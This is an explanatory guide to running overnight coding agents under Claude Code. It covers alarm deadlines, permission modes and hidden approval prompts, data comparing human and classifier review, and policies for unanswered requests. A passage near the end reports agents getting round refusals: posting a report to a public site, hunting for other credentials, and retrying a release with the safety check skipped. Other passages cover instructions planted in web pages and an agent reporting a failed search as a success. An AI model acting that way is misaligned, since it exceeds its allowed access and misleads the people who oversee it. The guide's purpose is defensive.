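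### How long a silence to allow

Once the company counts verified results, it can set an alarm to go off when too long passes without one. That time limit is the deadline that a liveness requirement needs, and the company can calculate it with basic probability.

If results arrive independently of one another at an average rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of none in *t* hours is e^(−*λt*), by the same reasoning as for faults in a test suite. The company chooses the probability *α* of a false alarm that it can accept, sets e^(−*λt*) equal to *α*, and solves for the time:

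*t* = ln(1/*α*) / *λ*.

For *α* = 1/1,000, ln(1/*α*) is about 6.9. If an agent normally produces four verified results an hour, the alarm should go off after 6.9/4 ≈ 1.7 hours without a result. At 0.5 results an hour, it should go off after 13.8 hours.

The 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm applies to each wait for the next result. An agent that produces four results an hour for eight hours a night has about 32 such waits, so it will cause a false alarm roughly once a month.

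The overnight agent is much slower. If six fixes in eight hours is normal, the rate is 0.75 an hour and the alarm would have to wait 9.2 hours, which is longer than the night. Accepting a false alarm in 1 of 20 waits shortens this to four hours, but then the alarm will wake somebody unnecessarily on about one healthy night in five. Counting the fixes in the morning works better. The chance that a healthy night produces none is e^(−6), or about 1 in 400, so a zero is strong evidence that something went wrong. However, the morning count comes too late to save the night's work, so any earlier warning has to come from a faster signal, such as an approval prompt that has been open for ten minutes.

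The formula fails when work comes in bursts. Suppose an agent still averages four results an hour, but delivers them in batches of eight because it runs the tests only after finishing a group of fixes. The results are no longer independent, since the first in a batch means seven more are coming. If a batch arrives every two hours, an alarm set at 1.7 hours goes off before every batch. If the batches arrive at random, the formula should use the rate of batches, 0.5 an hour, which gives a delay of 13.8 hours, eight times as long for the same average output.

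For irregular work, the company can use the gaps between past results to set the alarm just beyond the longest gap it considers normal. Estimating a 1-in-1,000 gap directly takes well over a thousand examples, so a small team will have to judge what is normal. The history must also come from a period when the agent was known to work. In the three-week run, the rate of memories used was zero, and with *λ* = 0 the formula gives an alarm that never goes off.

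### When an empty result is correct

The alarm should run only while there is work to do. A night without bug reports should produce no fixes, and if the alarm goes off anyway, the staff will soon learn to ignore alarms. But an empty task list can also mean that the search for tasks is broken.

*The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an app that was supposed to detect when a live show had started. After a code change, the program that periodically checked the database could no longer read the stored times, but no error was visible. It kept running, got zero results and did nothing through two days of shows. Zero results would have been correct on a day without shows, so the list of shows was the evidence of a fault.

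The company can likewise compare the agent's result with the bug tracker's own page. If the page lists 11 open reports and the agent found none, the agent is wrong. The company can also plant a harmless test report that every search for urgent bugs should return. A search that returns nothing has then certainly failed, while one that returns only the test report has probably worked. This test would have exposed the confusion between "urgent" and "P1" on the third morning, provided the test report carried the tracker's real label.

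In *Your AI Agent's Quietest Morning Is Where the Real Bugs Hide*, Liao describes automating a broader version of this check after incidents in which a broken system had shown "zero tasks" for 14 hours. Whenever the list is empty, the software must give a reason, such as "no jobs run on Sundays". It then compares the reason with the schedule, the day of the week and the time of the last successful run, and alerts someone if they don't match. Liao writes that the check caught two silent failures in its first week, though this too is an operator's unaudited claim.

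A reader's comment under Renze's post adds that an idle agent should state what it is waiting for and when it expects it. The expected time gives the wait a deadline. For the overnight agent, "no open reports, next check at 01:00" is an acceptable reason for silence if the tracker is empty and the 01:00 check takes place.

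## How an approval prompt stops an agent unseen

An agent stopped at an approval prompt can't report what it is waiting for. A language model produces text only when the runtime calls it, and the runtime normally doesn't call the model again until there is a result for the pending tool call. On the second night in the example, the agent therefore wrote nothing after 23:40, and only the runtime could have shown that the agent was waiting.

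### One tool call, six steps

Suppose the agent tries to run `npm install date-fns`, which downloads a small package for handling dates. Anthropic documents the order in which Claude Code checks such a command.

1. Claude Code runs any hooks, which are scripts the company has written to inspect calls before they run. A hook can refuse the call. If it approves the call, the next two steps still apply.
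2. It looks for a matching deny rule. If it finds one, it refuses the call, whatever the mode.
3. It looks for a matching ask rule. A match sends the call to a person for confirmation, even in the mode that otherwise skips approvals.
4. It applies the permission mode, which is the general policy for the session. Some modes approve the call here, and others pass it on.
5. It looks for a matching allow rule. It also approves some calls that need no rule, such as commands that only read files.
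6. If nothing has settled the call, it asks. In a terminal, it displays an approval prompt. In a program built on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for developers, it runs a function that the developer wrote (a callback) and waits for the answer.

The company had no hooks, and no deny or ask rules for npm. The session was in Manual mode, which passes an installation on to the next step. The only allow rule covered `npm test`, which doesn't match `npm install`, so the call reached the sixth step and the prompt opened.

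Operators can easily misjudge which calls will trigger an approval prompt. In Anthropic's rule system, a deny rule overrides an ask rule, and an ask rule overrides an allow rule, however specific each one is. If a company requires confirmation for every `git push` but allows pushes to one test branch, the agent will still stop for approval before pushing to that branch.

Rules also match the text of a command, which a model doesn't always write the same way. The rule for `npm test *` covers `timeout 30 npm test`, because Claude Code removes that prefix before matching. It doesn't cover a test preceded by an unfamiliar variable, as in `LOGIN_DEBUG=1 npm test`. An agent could therefore run the company's tests for three weeks without a prompt, then stop on the night it first adds a debugging variable. In Manual mode, changing directories and then running git causes a prompt even if both commands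 only read, because git can run scripts it finds in the new directory. Any shell command longer than 10,000 characters also causes a prompt.

### What each mode does, and how the defaults moved

The table describes a terminal session. It combines the September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* with the changes in the November version.

| Mode | What runs without asking | What happens to other calls when nobody is there |
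|---|---|---|
| Manual | File reads and read-only commands | They wait at a prompt |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands in the working folder | They wait at a prompt |
| Plan | Research, but no edits | The agent waits for someone to approve its plan |
| Auto | Whatever the classifier lets through | Claude Code blocks most of them, but some wait at a prompt |
| Don't ask | Read-only actions and calls approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
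| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Calls that match an ask rule wait at a prompt |

A terminal session left unattended overnight in auto mode can still stop at an approval prompt. Ask rules still cause prompts, as does the agent's first use of its file tools to read something outside the working folder. Prompts also return after the classifier has blocked several actions. In auto and bypass modes, a request to approve deleting a critical directory expires after two minutes, but a prompt from an ask rule has no time limit.

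The session may not be in auto mode. Claude Code starts it in Manual mode if the chosen model doesn't support auto mode or if Anthropic has temporarily turned auto mode off on its servers. The session would then run overnight under a different policy from the one the company selected.

The defaults have changed several times this year. Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) introduced auto mode as a research preview. By September, it was the default for terminal sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, but Enterprise customers still started in Manual. From version 2.1.283, terminal sessions on every plan start in auto mode.

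Developers can run Claude Code without a terminal by using the command `claude -p` or the Agent SDK. According to Anthropic, these runs have started in Manual mode since version 2.1.302 unless the developer chooses another mode. Some of them could previously start in auto mode, for example on a third-party cloud provider. A company in that position could install an update and find Claude Code refusing commands that auto mode's classifier used to approve, even though the company hadn't changed any settings.

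Updates have also made existing modes stop in more situations. In June, Anthropic (2026) changed the accept-edits mode so that it prompts for approval before writing files that can run code, such as shell startup files. According to Anthropic's release notes, from version 2.1.200 the dialogs in which the agent asks a clarifying question no longer continue by themselves unless the user turns on an idle timeout, so a run that used to move past an unanswered question now waits there. Naming the mode in the command that starts the run protects against a change to the default mode, but it doesn't help when the mode's behaviour changes.

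### How the question gets lost

The simplest reason a prompt goes unseen is that nobody is in the office, and a monitoring screen doesn't necessarily help. Claude Code has one called agent view, which lists background sessions and puts those that need an answer at the top. Anthropic notes that it leaves out interactive sessions open in other terminals until someone moves them to the background, so an employee who checked the screen from home would not have seen the overnight session. Agent view can also send a notification when a background session starts to need input, but the documentation describes this only while the view is open.

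An agent that runs inside a developer's own program may have no terminal, so the approval request goes to the callback. Anthropic warns that the callback "can stay pending indefinitely" and that the agent remains paused until it returns. The company's callback might post a message to a chat channel and wait for somebody to click a button. If the message fails to send, or nobody reads the channel after six, the callback doesn't return. The agent hasn't crashed, so nothing restarts it. Testing can easily miss a broken callback because, according to Anthropic, Claude Code doesn't run it for calls that an earlier step has approved.

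Other products also behave differently depending on whether the developer has supplied a callback. Qoder, another coding agent, calls the developer's callback and waits for the application to allow or deny the request. Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input* explains that in the data company's agent toolkit, a request that needs permission fails if the developer hasn't supplied a callback. Claude Code also refuses such a request by default when it has no callback or other way to get an answer. A developer who has only seen requests refused for lack of a callback may not expect the agent to wait when a callback never answers.

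If a program disconnects from a running agent and starts a new session, an old approval request may still be waiting in the runtime with no dialog to display it. Letta, which makes software for running agents, gives developers one function that lists the waiting requests and another that sends them to the new session's callback. The second function returns "recovered: true" once the runtime has received the recovery command, although the person may not have decided yet. A developer who takes "recovered" to mean "answered" may think the agent is working again while it is still waiting for approval.

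A person can also answer a prompt in the wrong place. Agent view has a panel for replying to a session without opening it. Anthropic says a reply typed there can answer an ordinary question but not a permission prompt. The message joins a queue, and the session keeps waiting until somebody opens it and answers the dialog. Someone who types "yes, go ahead" at night could find the same prompt still open in the morning.

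Restarting the agent may not clear the prompt either. According to Anthropic, when a supervising program stops a `claude -p` run with the usual termination signal, Claude Code leaves an open permission prompt unanswered and continues the unfinished turn when someone resumes the session. A script that restarts a quiet agent would therefore probably bring it back to the same prompt.

Agents can also hand part of their work to a subagent, a helper with its own instructions that reports back when it has finished. In Claude Code, subagents now start in the background by default. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that their approval prompts appear in the main session, with the name of the subagent that needs the answer. If nobody is watching that session, the subagent stops, but the main agent may carry on with something else, so the run still looks busy. An unofficial guide, dak-dev's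 *Agents*, says instead that Claude Code refused whatever a background subagent had no advance approval for. If that was accurate for an earlier version, Claude Code now waits for an answer where it used to refuse.

A command can also get stuck after the permission system has approved it. Some installers print a question such as "Proceed? (y/n)" and read the reply from standard input, the channel through which a program receives typed text. If that channel is open and nobody types, the installer waits, whereas if the runtime has closed it, the installer will usually give up or take its default answer. The runtime has no pending approval request to report because it has already approved the command, so the wait looks like a slow installation. Many installers have an option, often `-y` or `--yes`, that skips the question.

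### A blocked night in the records

The records from the second night might look like those below. The agent takes about 2.4 minutes per action. Providers measure a model's use in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and the token counts here are invented for illustration.

| Time | Process status | Heartbeat | Tokens used so far | Last completed action | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
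| 23:00 | Running | On time | 0 | None | The run starts |
| 23:38 | Running | On time | 410,000 | No. 16, at 23:38 | A file edit finishes |
| 23:40 | Running | On time | 436,000 | No. 16, at 23:38 | The model requests the installation and the prompt opens |
| 23:50 | Running | On time | 436,000 | No. 16, at 23:38 | The prompt has been open for 10 minutes |
| 02:00 | Running | On time | 436,000 | No. 16, at 23:38 | The prompt has been open for 2 hours 20 minutes |
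| 07:00 | Running | On time | 436,000 | No. 16, at 23:38 | Staff arrive and find no code |

The process status and heartbeat are useless here because neither changes all night. The token count and last completed action do show that something changed, because both had been updating every few minutes and stopped after 23:40.

The token count and the last completed action don't show that the agent is waiting for a person. If the agent had started a 90-minute test suite at 23:40, the token count would also have stayed flat, because the runtime wouldn't have called the model while the tests ran. The last completed action would still have been the edit at 23:38. To avoid a false alarm during the tests, a watchdog that relied on either signal would have to wait at least 90 minutes before reporting a real approval prompt. Two other signals let it distinguish the cases much sooner.

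| Signal | Waiting at an approval prompt | Running a long test suite | Command waiting for a yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process status | Running | Running | Running |
| Heartbeat | On time | On time | On time |
| Tokens used | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Last completed action | Getting older | Getting older | Getting older |
| Open approval request | Yes | No | No |
| The command's own process | Not started | Using the processor | Idle |

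The open request is the better of the two, and agent view uses it. The screen groups sessions under "Needs input" or "Working", and its reply panel shows how long a session has been waiting for an answer. The age at the end of each row instead counts from the start of the session. At 07:00, the row would show eight hours both for a blocked session and for one that had worked all night, while the panel would show that the blocked one had waited seven hours and twenty minutes. A monitoring script can read the session states with the command `claude agents --json`.

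When the wait is inside a command, the only clue in the table is the idle process. This is weaker evidence, because a command waiting for a slow server also uses almost no processor time. If an idle command has an open input channel, the last line it printed is worth checking, since it will often be the question.

These checks are less reliable when several agents share a run. If the main agent continues while a subagent waits for approval, the token count keeps rising and actions keep finishing, so the run can look healthy. The company would need to track open requests and the last completed action for each agent separately.

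### How soon a run stops

Prompts don't have to be common to ruin a night. Suppose the agent needs 200 actions in 480 minutes and each action, independently of the others, has a 3% chance of causing a prompt. The chance that the whole night passes without one is

(1 − 0.03)^200 = 0.97^200 ≈ 0.002,

or about 0.2%.

To find when the run stops on average, let *m* be the expected number of actions up to and including the first one that prompts. The agent always attempts one action. With probability 0.97 that action doesn't prompt, and the agent is back where it started, with *m* more to expect. So

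*m* = 1 + 0.97*m*, which gives *m* = 1/0.03 ≈ 33.

At 2.4 minutes an action, the average run halts after about 80 minutes, at 00:20, and the agent spends the remaining 400 minutes waiting. Half of all runs would stop by action 23, after 55 minutes. The company's agent stopped at action 17, which isn't unusually early, since about 40% of runs would have stopped by then.

Even if only 1% of actions cause a prompt, the chance of a 200-action night without one is 0.99^200, or about 13%. For a 95% chance, the rate would have to fall to about one prompt in 3,900 actions, which is nearly 20 nights of work.

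The 3% figure and the independence are both assumptions. Real prompts often cluster, because an agent that needs one unusual command tends to need several. If prompts still averaged six a night but arrived at random in groups of three, the company would expect two groups a night, and the chance of a night without prompts would be e^(−2), or about 14%. Clustering can also make the problem easier to fix, since one allow rule may remove a whole group. The company can estimate its own rate from past sessions if its logs include the prompts that a developer approved immediately.

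### When the runtime refuses instead of waiting

A runtime can avoid the hidden block by refusing every call that would otherwise cause a prompt. Don't-ask mode does this, and so does `claude -p` in Manual mode when no callback or other program can answer the prompt. If one can, Anthropic says, the run waits for its answer unless the developer adds `--permission-prompts none`. With that option, Claude Code refuses the call, tells the model that nobody can approve it and that it shouldn't try again, and continues the run. Since 6 November, Anthropic has offered a similar setting for terminal sessions, `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting`.

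With the figures above, the agent would now run all night. If a refusal didn't change what it did next, it would attempt all 200 actions and complete about 194, compared with an average of about 32 before a hidden prompt blocked it.

The agent could still finish disappointingly few fixes. If each fix takes 25 actions, the chance that one goes through without a refusal is 0.97^25, or about 47%. On average, fewer than four of eight fixes would avoid a refusal. The others might still succeed, because the model can often find another way. If it is refused permission to install the date package, it might write its own date functions, which might pass the tests. It might also skip the bug and move on to the next one.

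A refusal therefore doesn't stop the run, and it may not make the run count as failed. Claude Code returns exit code 0, the conventional signal for success, unless the run fails. A scheduler that checks only this code may record a night with six refusals as a success. When a developer requests the output as a stream of structured messages, the final message lists the refusals under `permission_denials`. If the company's script saves only the text of the morning summary, it discards that list.

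Refused calls aren't the only reason a non-interactive run can finish with something missing. Anthropic describes two others that leave little trace:

- If the configuration for an external tool server is invalid, Claude Code skips that server, continues and exits cleanly. It prints a warning when a person runs the command by hand in a terminal. When another program captures the error output, as a scheduler often does, the warning disappears and the error appears only in a field of the structured output.
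- If a background subagent is still working when the main agent has finished, the run stays open for it. After ten minutes of continuous idle waiting, by default, Claude Code stops the subagent and discards its partial result.

In auto mode, a `claude -p` run that has nowhere to send an approval prompt also keeps working after repeated blocks, but without taking the blocked actions. The company gets a finished run and a summary by morning, but it has to compare the list of refusals with the list of fixes to learn which bugs the agent had no permission to fix.

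## Deciding what needs approval and what happens when nobody answers

The company can settle most permission questions before the agent starts. For each kind of action, it can allow the action in advance, forbid it, ask a person each time, or leave the decision to an automatic reviewer such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. Only asking a person requires someone to be awake, so any action in that group can stall an overnight run until someone answers.

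### Sorting actions by stakes and reversibility

In most cases, you can decide whether an action needs approval by asking how much harm it would do if the agent had misread the situation, and whether someone could fully undo that harm in the morning.

| Action | Worst likely result | Can someone undo it? | Overnight treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests or edit files on the agent's own branch | Bad code that nobody has merged | Yes, with version control | Allow |
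| Install a package the project doesn't already list | Unknown code runs on the machine | Partly | Automatic review |
| Release a fix to the live website | Customers run into a new bug | Mostly, by restoring the old version | Ask a person |
| Email a customer | The company makes a false promise | No | Ask a person |
| Delete customer records or change the agent's own permissions | Permanent loss, or an agent without limits | Perhaps not | Forbid |

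Reading a file can be a high-stakes action even though it changes nothing, because nobody can undo the exposure of a password. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but 61.7% would never let an agent read sensitive data.

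The company can often make an action reversible and then allow it. For example, the agent could save its email to the customer as a draft for a person to send in the morning. Developers seem to want this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the answers called for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible.

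Allow rules often cover too much. A rule that allows any Python command in effect allows everything, since a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic found in June that 5% of users allowed every shell command and another 43% had broad rules like the Python one. Auto mode ignores such rules.

A prohibition that exists only as an instruction to the model can fail to block anything. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines the security rules that developers write in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that Claude Code reads. By an automated count, only 16.6% of these rules matched a control that the software could enforce, and human annotators' labels suggest the true share is lower. For instance, no permission pattern can check "never commit secrets", because the rule depends on what a file contains. Auto mode's classifier considers limits that a user states in conversation,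 but Anthropic warns that these can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

### What people catch when they approve by hand

The case for asking people less often rests largely on data that Anthropic published in August 2026. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks.

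The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve those 97. Testing whether reviewers catch the other three requires showing them requests they should refuse.

Anthropic tested whether people would approve dangerous commands. Through a research firm, it hired 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew the firm was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier.

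The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier had let through, so both stopped the same 137 commands and neither stopped 110. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier's 937.

The share of dangerous commands that the testers stopped also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a likely cause, but people who click quickly may also see more prompts, which would explain part of the drop.

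The 13.6% may not be a reliable measure of how careful people are in general. Anthropic ran the study on a product it sells. The testers worked in a prepared environment, where they would have lost nothing if a folder was deleted, and a developer might check a command more carefully if it affected her own code. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions involved people's own work, but users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

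The study also gives little information about how much useful work the classifier blocks. A classifier that refused every command would have scored 100%. The best figure is older and comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by the company's employees. At that rate, about 10% of bug fixes that take 25 actions would run into at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.996^25), though most of those fixes may still succeed.

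Errors can do more harm in systems that decide an agent's permissions before a task begins. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that predict which permissions each task will need. One model withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks and another did so in 11%.

### Independent evidence

Research from outside Anthropic supports the claim that people stop reading requests closely. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments. Their approval of code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so generally looser standards don't explain the change.

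Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review approval prompts carefully. In the survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code often approved some type of action without close review. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. All of these answers are self-reported, so the real habits are probably worse.

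In the most useful independent comparison, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Average prompts |
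|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the participant | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Rules the participant had written (allow, ask or never) | about 40% | 10.9 |

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When later asked about unrequested actions, they approved two thirds of them. The model passed all seven unrequested actions to participants, who approved 46% of them. The second and third groups saw far fewer prompts than the first, but neither blocked more. However, the session was too short to show much of the benefit of sparing people a long run of prompts. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, which weakens comparisons with that group.

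People in Yan's study blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, since an unrequested $12 insurance policy is much less serious than a dangerous command. But Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action instead of shell commands, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal, while Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad command in a long series of good ones. The 13.6% may therefore reflect the wording and mix of the prompts as much as how carefully people can judge.

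The classifier has also done much worse than 89%. In Anthropic's own March test, it missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped while trying to help. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) stress-tested it in April with deliberately ambiguous requests. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that, in outside testing, the classifier missed up to 81% of dangerous actions and never reviewed 36.8% of all actions. Much of that 36.8% is probably ordinary edits inside the project folder, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier.

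The classifier has a known weakness with ambiguous requests. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, it recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model, so the 81% may be out of date. The August study can't show whether the weakness remains, because it used clearly dangerous commands.

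The developer Simon Willison replied to the August data the next day. He agreed that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but noted that it would have let through 11% of dangerous commands. He also asked for more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

### Who should decide

The contrast between prompts and plans is the strongest argument for asking people fewer and weightier questions. A plan describes the whole job and arrives while the person who asked for the work is still there. The company could have its agent write a plan at 5 p.m. and let a developer correct it before they go home. The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that people engage with them, but not that they would spot a dangerous step, since a rejection may only mean that the user wanted a different approach.

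Automatic review is as available at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m. It works least well when the decision depends on information the classifier isn't given. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and tool results so that neither can sway the classifier toward a bad decision. As a result, when an agent tries to cancel a job, the classifier can't determine whether the job's name came from a search or the agent made it up.

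Someone who knows the system can check each step, so a person should still approve every step on live infrastructure, however tiresome that is. Anthropic itself recommends reviewing high-stakes changes by hand, and it wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for users who already check each action carefully. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most of his work but checks each call himself when a session touches production systems.

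These arguments apply to different rows of the table, so the company doesn't have to choose one policy for everything. Engineers at Nuro, an autonomous-driving company, combine deny rules for the most dangerous commands with a classifier that judges the rest. In Vorwerck's account, which Anthropic published, one of their agents worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes for people to review in the morning. A software company could similarly have its agent prepare releases overnight for someone to approve at 9 a.m.

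### When automatic review goes back to asking

Auto mode reduces the number of approval prompts that nobody sees but doesn't eliminate them, because Claude Code returns to manual approval after automatic review blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In a terminal session, approving the waiting action with one keypress turns automatic review back on, but the agent stays stopped overnight if nobody is there to press the key.

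The classifier's blocks are more likely to come together than random blocks would be. For example, by default it blocks downloading a package from a public source when the company has its own. The agent will probably try again, and in most sessions Claude Code shows it only "Blocked by classifier", so its next attempt may be a guess that is blocked for the same reason. Three such attempts at 2.4 minutes each would stop the run in about seven minutes. If the classifier instead blocked 3% of actions at random, a 200-action night would have about six blocks, but three in a row would happen on only about one night in 190.

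Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but the total keeps growing while the session stays open. At six blocks a night, a session that nobody restarts would reach 20 on its fourth night. Anthropic doesn't let users change either limit. It says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the company's systems, which an administrator can supply in the settings.

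Anthropic has changed what Claude Code does when a non-interactive run (`claude -p`) reaches the limit. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code ended the process because there was nobody to ask. This lost the rest of the night's work but made the problem obvious. Now, a run with nowhere to send a request continues without the blocked actions. A company that relies on either behaviour should test its installed version.

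### What to do with an unanswered request

The runtime also needs a policy for approval requests that nobody answers. It can wait, refuse the action and let the agent continue, refuse it and stop the run, or pass the request to someone on call.

Take the same night as before, with 480 minutes, 2.4 minutes per action and a 3% chance that an action causes a prompt. Suppose the runtime refuses any request that has waited 15 minutes. Each action then takes an average of

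2.4 + 0.03 × 15 = 2.85 minutes,

so the agent attempts 480/2.85 ≈ 168 actions, of which about five end in a refusal. The waiting costs about 76 minutes, but that is far better than an unlimited wait, which stops the average run at its 33rd action.

The table compares this with other policies. Its last column assumes each fix takes 25 actions and counts only the fixes that avoid a refusal. In the last row, someone on call approves four out of five requests after an average of five minutes, and the rest expire after 15 minutes.

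| Policy | Actions attempted | Refused | Fixes without a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait without limit | 33 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Refuse at once and stop the run | 33 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Refuse after 15 minutes and continue | 168 | 5 | 3.1 |
| Refuse at once and continue | 200 | 6 | 3.7 |
| Refuse at once and move to the next bug | 200 | 6 | 5.3 |
| Pass to someone on call | 184 | 1 | 6.3 |

Waiting 15 minutes for approval is worthwhile only if somebody might answer in that time. If nobody is on call, refusing the request immediately lets the agent take 32 more actions without losing any chance of approval.

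After a refusal, moving to the next bug works better than continuing with the same one because the agent spends no more time on a fix that may be impossible. The list has to be long enough, since the agent would start about 11 bugs during the night. The simplest way to do this is to give each bug its own run, so that a refusal stops only that run. The figures slightly understate how well the policies that continue perform, because an agent sometimes completes a fix another way after a refusal.

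The on-call policy produces the most fixes, even though it completes fewer actions than immediate refusal. But it interrupts someone five or six times a night. Few people would tolerate that for long, and those who did would probably start approving requests while half asleep. It makes more sense to wake someone only for a request that blocks valuable work and can't wait until morning, and to refuse the others at once.

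Published data on how long requests wait are scarce. Participants in Yan's study who approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each, but they were sitting in front of the screen. In *Habituation at the Gate*, response times rose 3.5-fold as reviewers gained experience, which the study links to a growing queue of work, but those reviewers were checking finished code. Neither figure measures how long a prompt waits when nobody is watching. The company can measure this by recording when each request opens and when someone answers it. If people almost never answer after ten minutes, a 15-minute deadline wastes five minutes every time it expires.

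### When it is unsafe to continue

An agent can usually skip a refused action and work on something else. It shouldn't go on to a later action that the refused one was meant to protect. For example, if it is allowed to change a database's structure but is refused permission to back it up first, it shouldn't make the change. Moving on is also unsafe when the refusal leaves a job half done. If the agent has taken the login service offline and then needs permission to restart it, customers stay locked out while it waits or does unrelated work. In both cases, the company should treat the steps as one action and approve all of them before the first begins.

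The agent may also look for a way around the refusal. Anthropic's internal records include several cases of agents working around obstacles. One agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. Another got a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials. A third retried a failed release with an option that skipped the safety check. The classifier stopped the attempted publication, and Anthropic designed it to block the other two kinds of action as well.

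A refusal message can help the agent act appropriately by specifying whether a person said no or nobody answered. A model that receives only "permission denied" can't distinguish the two. If nobody answered by the deadline, the agent can leave the action for the morning. If a person refused, the message also needs to specify whether they objected to that one command or to the whole approach, a distinction that Salerno and colleagues recommend building into permission systems. For example, someone who refuses to let an agent delete a folder probably doesn't want it to empty the folder file by file.

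Several refusals close together may mean that the agent has misunderstood its task or is following instructions planted in a web page. Anthropic originally described the limits of three and 20 blocks as a safeguard against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user doesn't want. Since `claude -p` can now continue past those limits, the company running the agent may want its own script to stop the run and report the refusals.

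### What a request must contain

Someone who gets a request at 23:40, away from the office, can judge only what the message contains. For the package installation that stopped the agent on the second night, it might read:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | Run `npm install date-fns` in the project folder. This downloads a package from the public npm registry. Removing it later is easy, but any code it runs during installation can't be undone. |
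| Reason | The agent says it needs the package to fix the date error in bug 212. |
| Deadline | 23:55 |
| Default | If nobody answers, refuse the installation, leave bug 212 and start bug 215. |
| Recipient | The developer on call tonight |

The runtime should copy the action into the approval request from the tool call, not from the agent's description. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected. Only the agent can give the reason for an action, so the request should present the reason as the agent's claim. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier because they might be persuasive and wrong, and such explanations could persuade a tired developer too.

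The developer can tell from the default what will happen if she ignores the message. Here the consequence is one bug, which can wait. If the default were to leave the login service offline, she would know to get up. The message should go to one person, because when it goes to a whole team, everyone can assume that somebody else will answer.

Some requests look harmless unless the approver knows what came before. Reading a customer list and sending a file to an outside address may each be allowed, but doing one after the other gives away the list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests ways of showing approvers this context, with 80 volunteers who each judged 12 requests in one of four layouts. The simplest layout omits the details of the action, while the fullest links the request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined effect. For an overnight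 agent, one extra line would often be enough, such as "Twenty minutes ago, the agent read the customer list."

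## Keeping failed tool calls from passing as results

On the third night in the example, the agent's search for urgent bugs failed, and the agent reported the result as though the search had worked. No approval rule would have prevented this, because the agent had permission for everything it did.

An error can get lost in three ways before it reaches a person. A program can catch it without reporting it, so nothing downstream receives it. A series of programs can pass it along but drop its cause. Or a language model can receive the error as input and write something believable that hides it. Wu's study of one agent system includes an incident of each kind.

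### A status file that always recorded success

One of Wu's jobs used a language model to write a weekly review. When the model call failed, a script took over, filtered the input line by line, and sent out the leftover section headings as if they were the review. It then wrote `"llm": true` in the job's status file, as it did after every run, whether or not the model had answered. The result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks. Wu classes the incident as fabrication, even though no model wrote the text, because the script produced something that looked like a review.

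The status line was a constant, so it carried no information. The script should have written it only after receiving a response from the model.

Wu's daily audit had a similar flaw. Its summary counted only checks with the status "fail". Checks that crashed had the status "error", so the summary omitted them and reported that every rule held.

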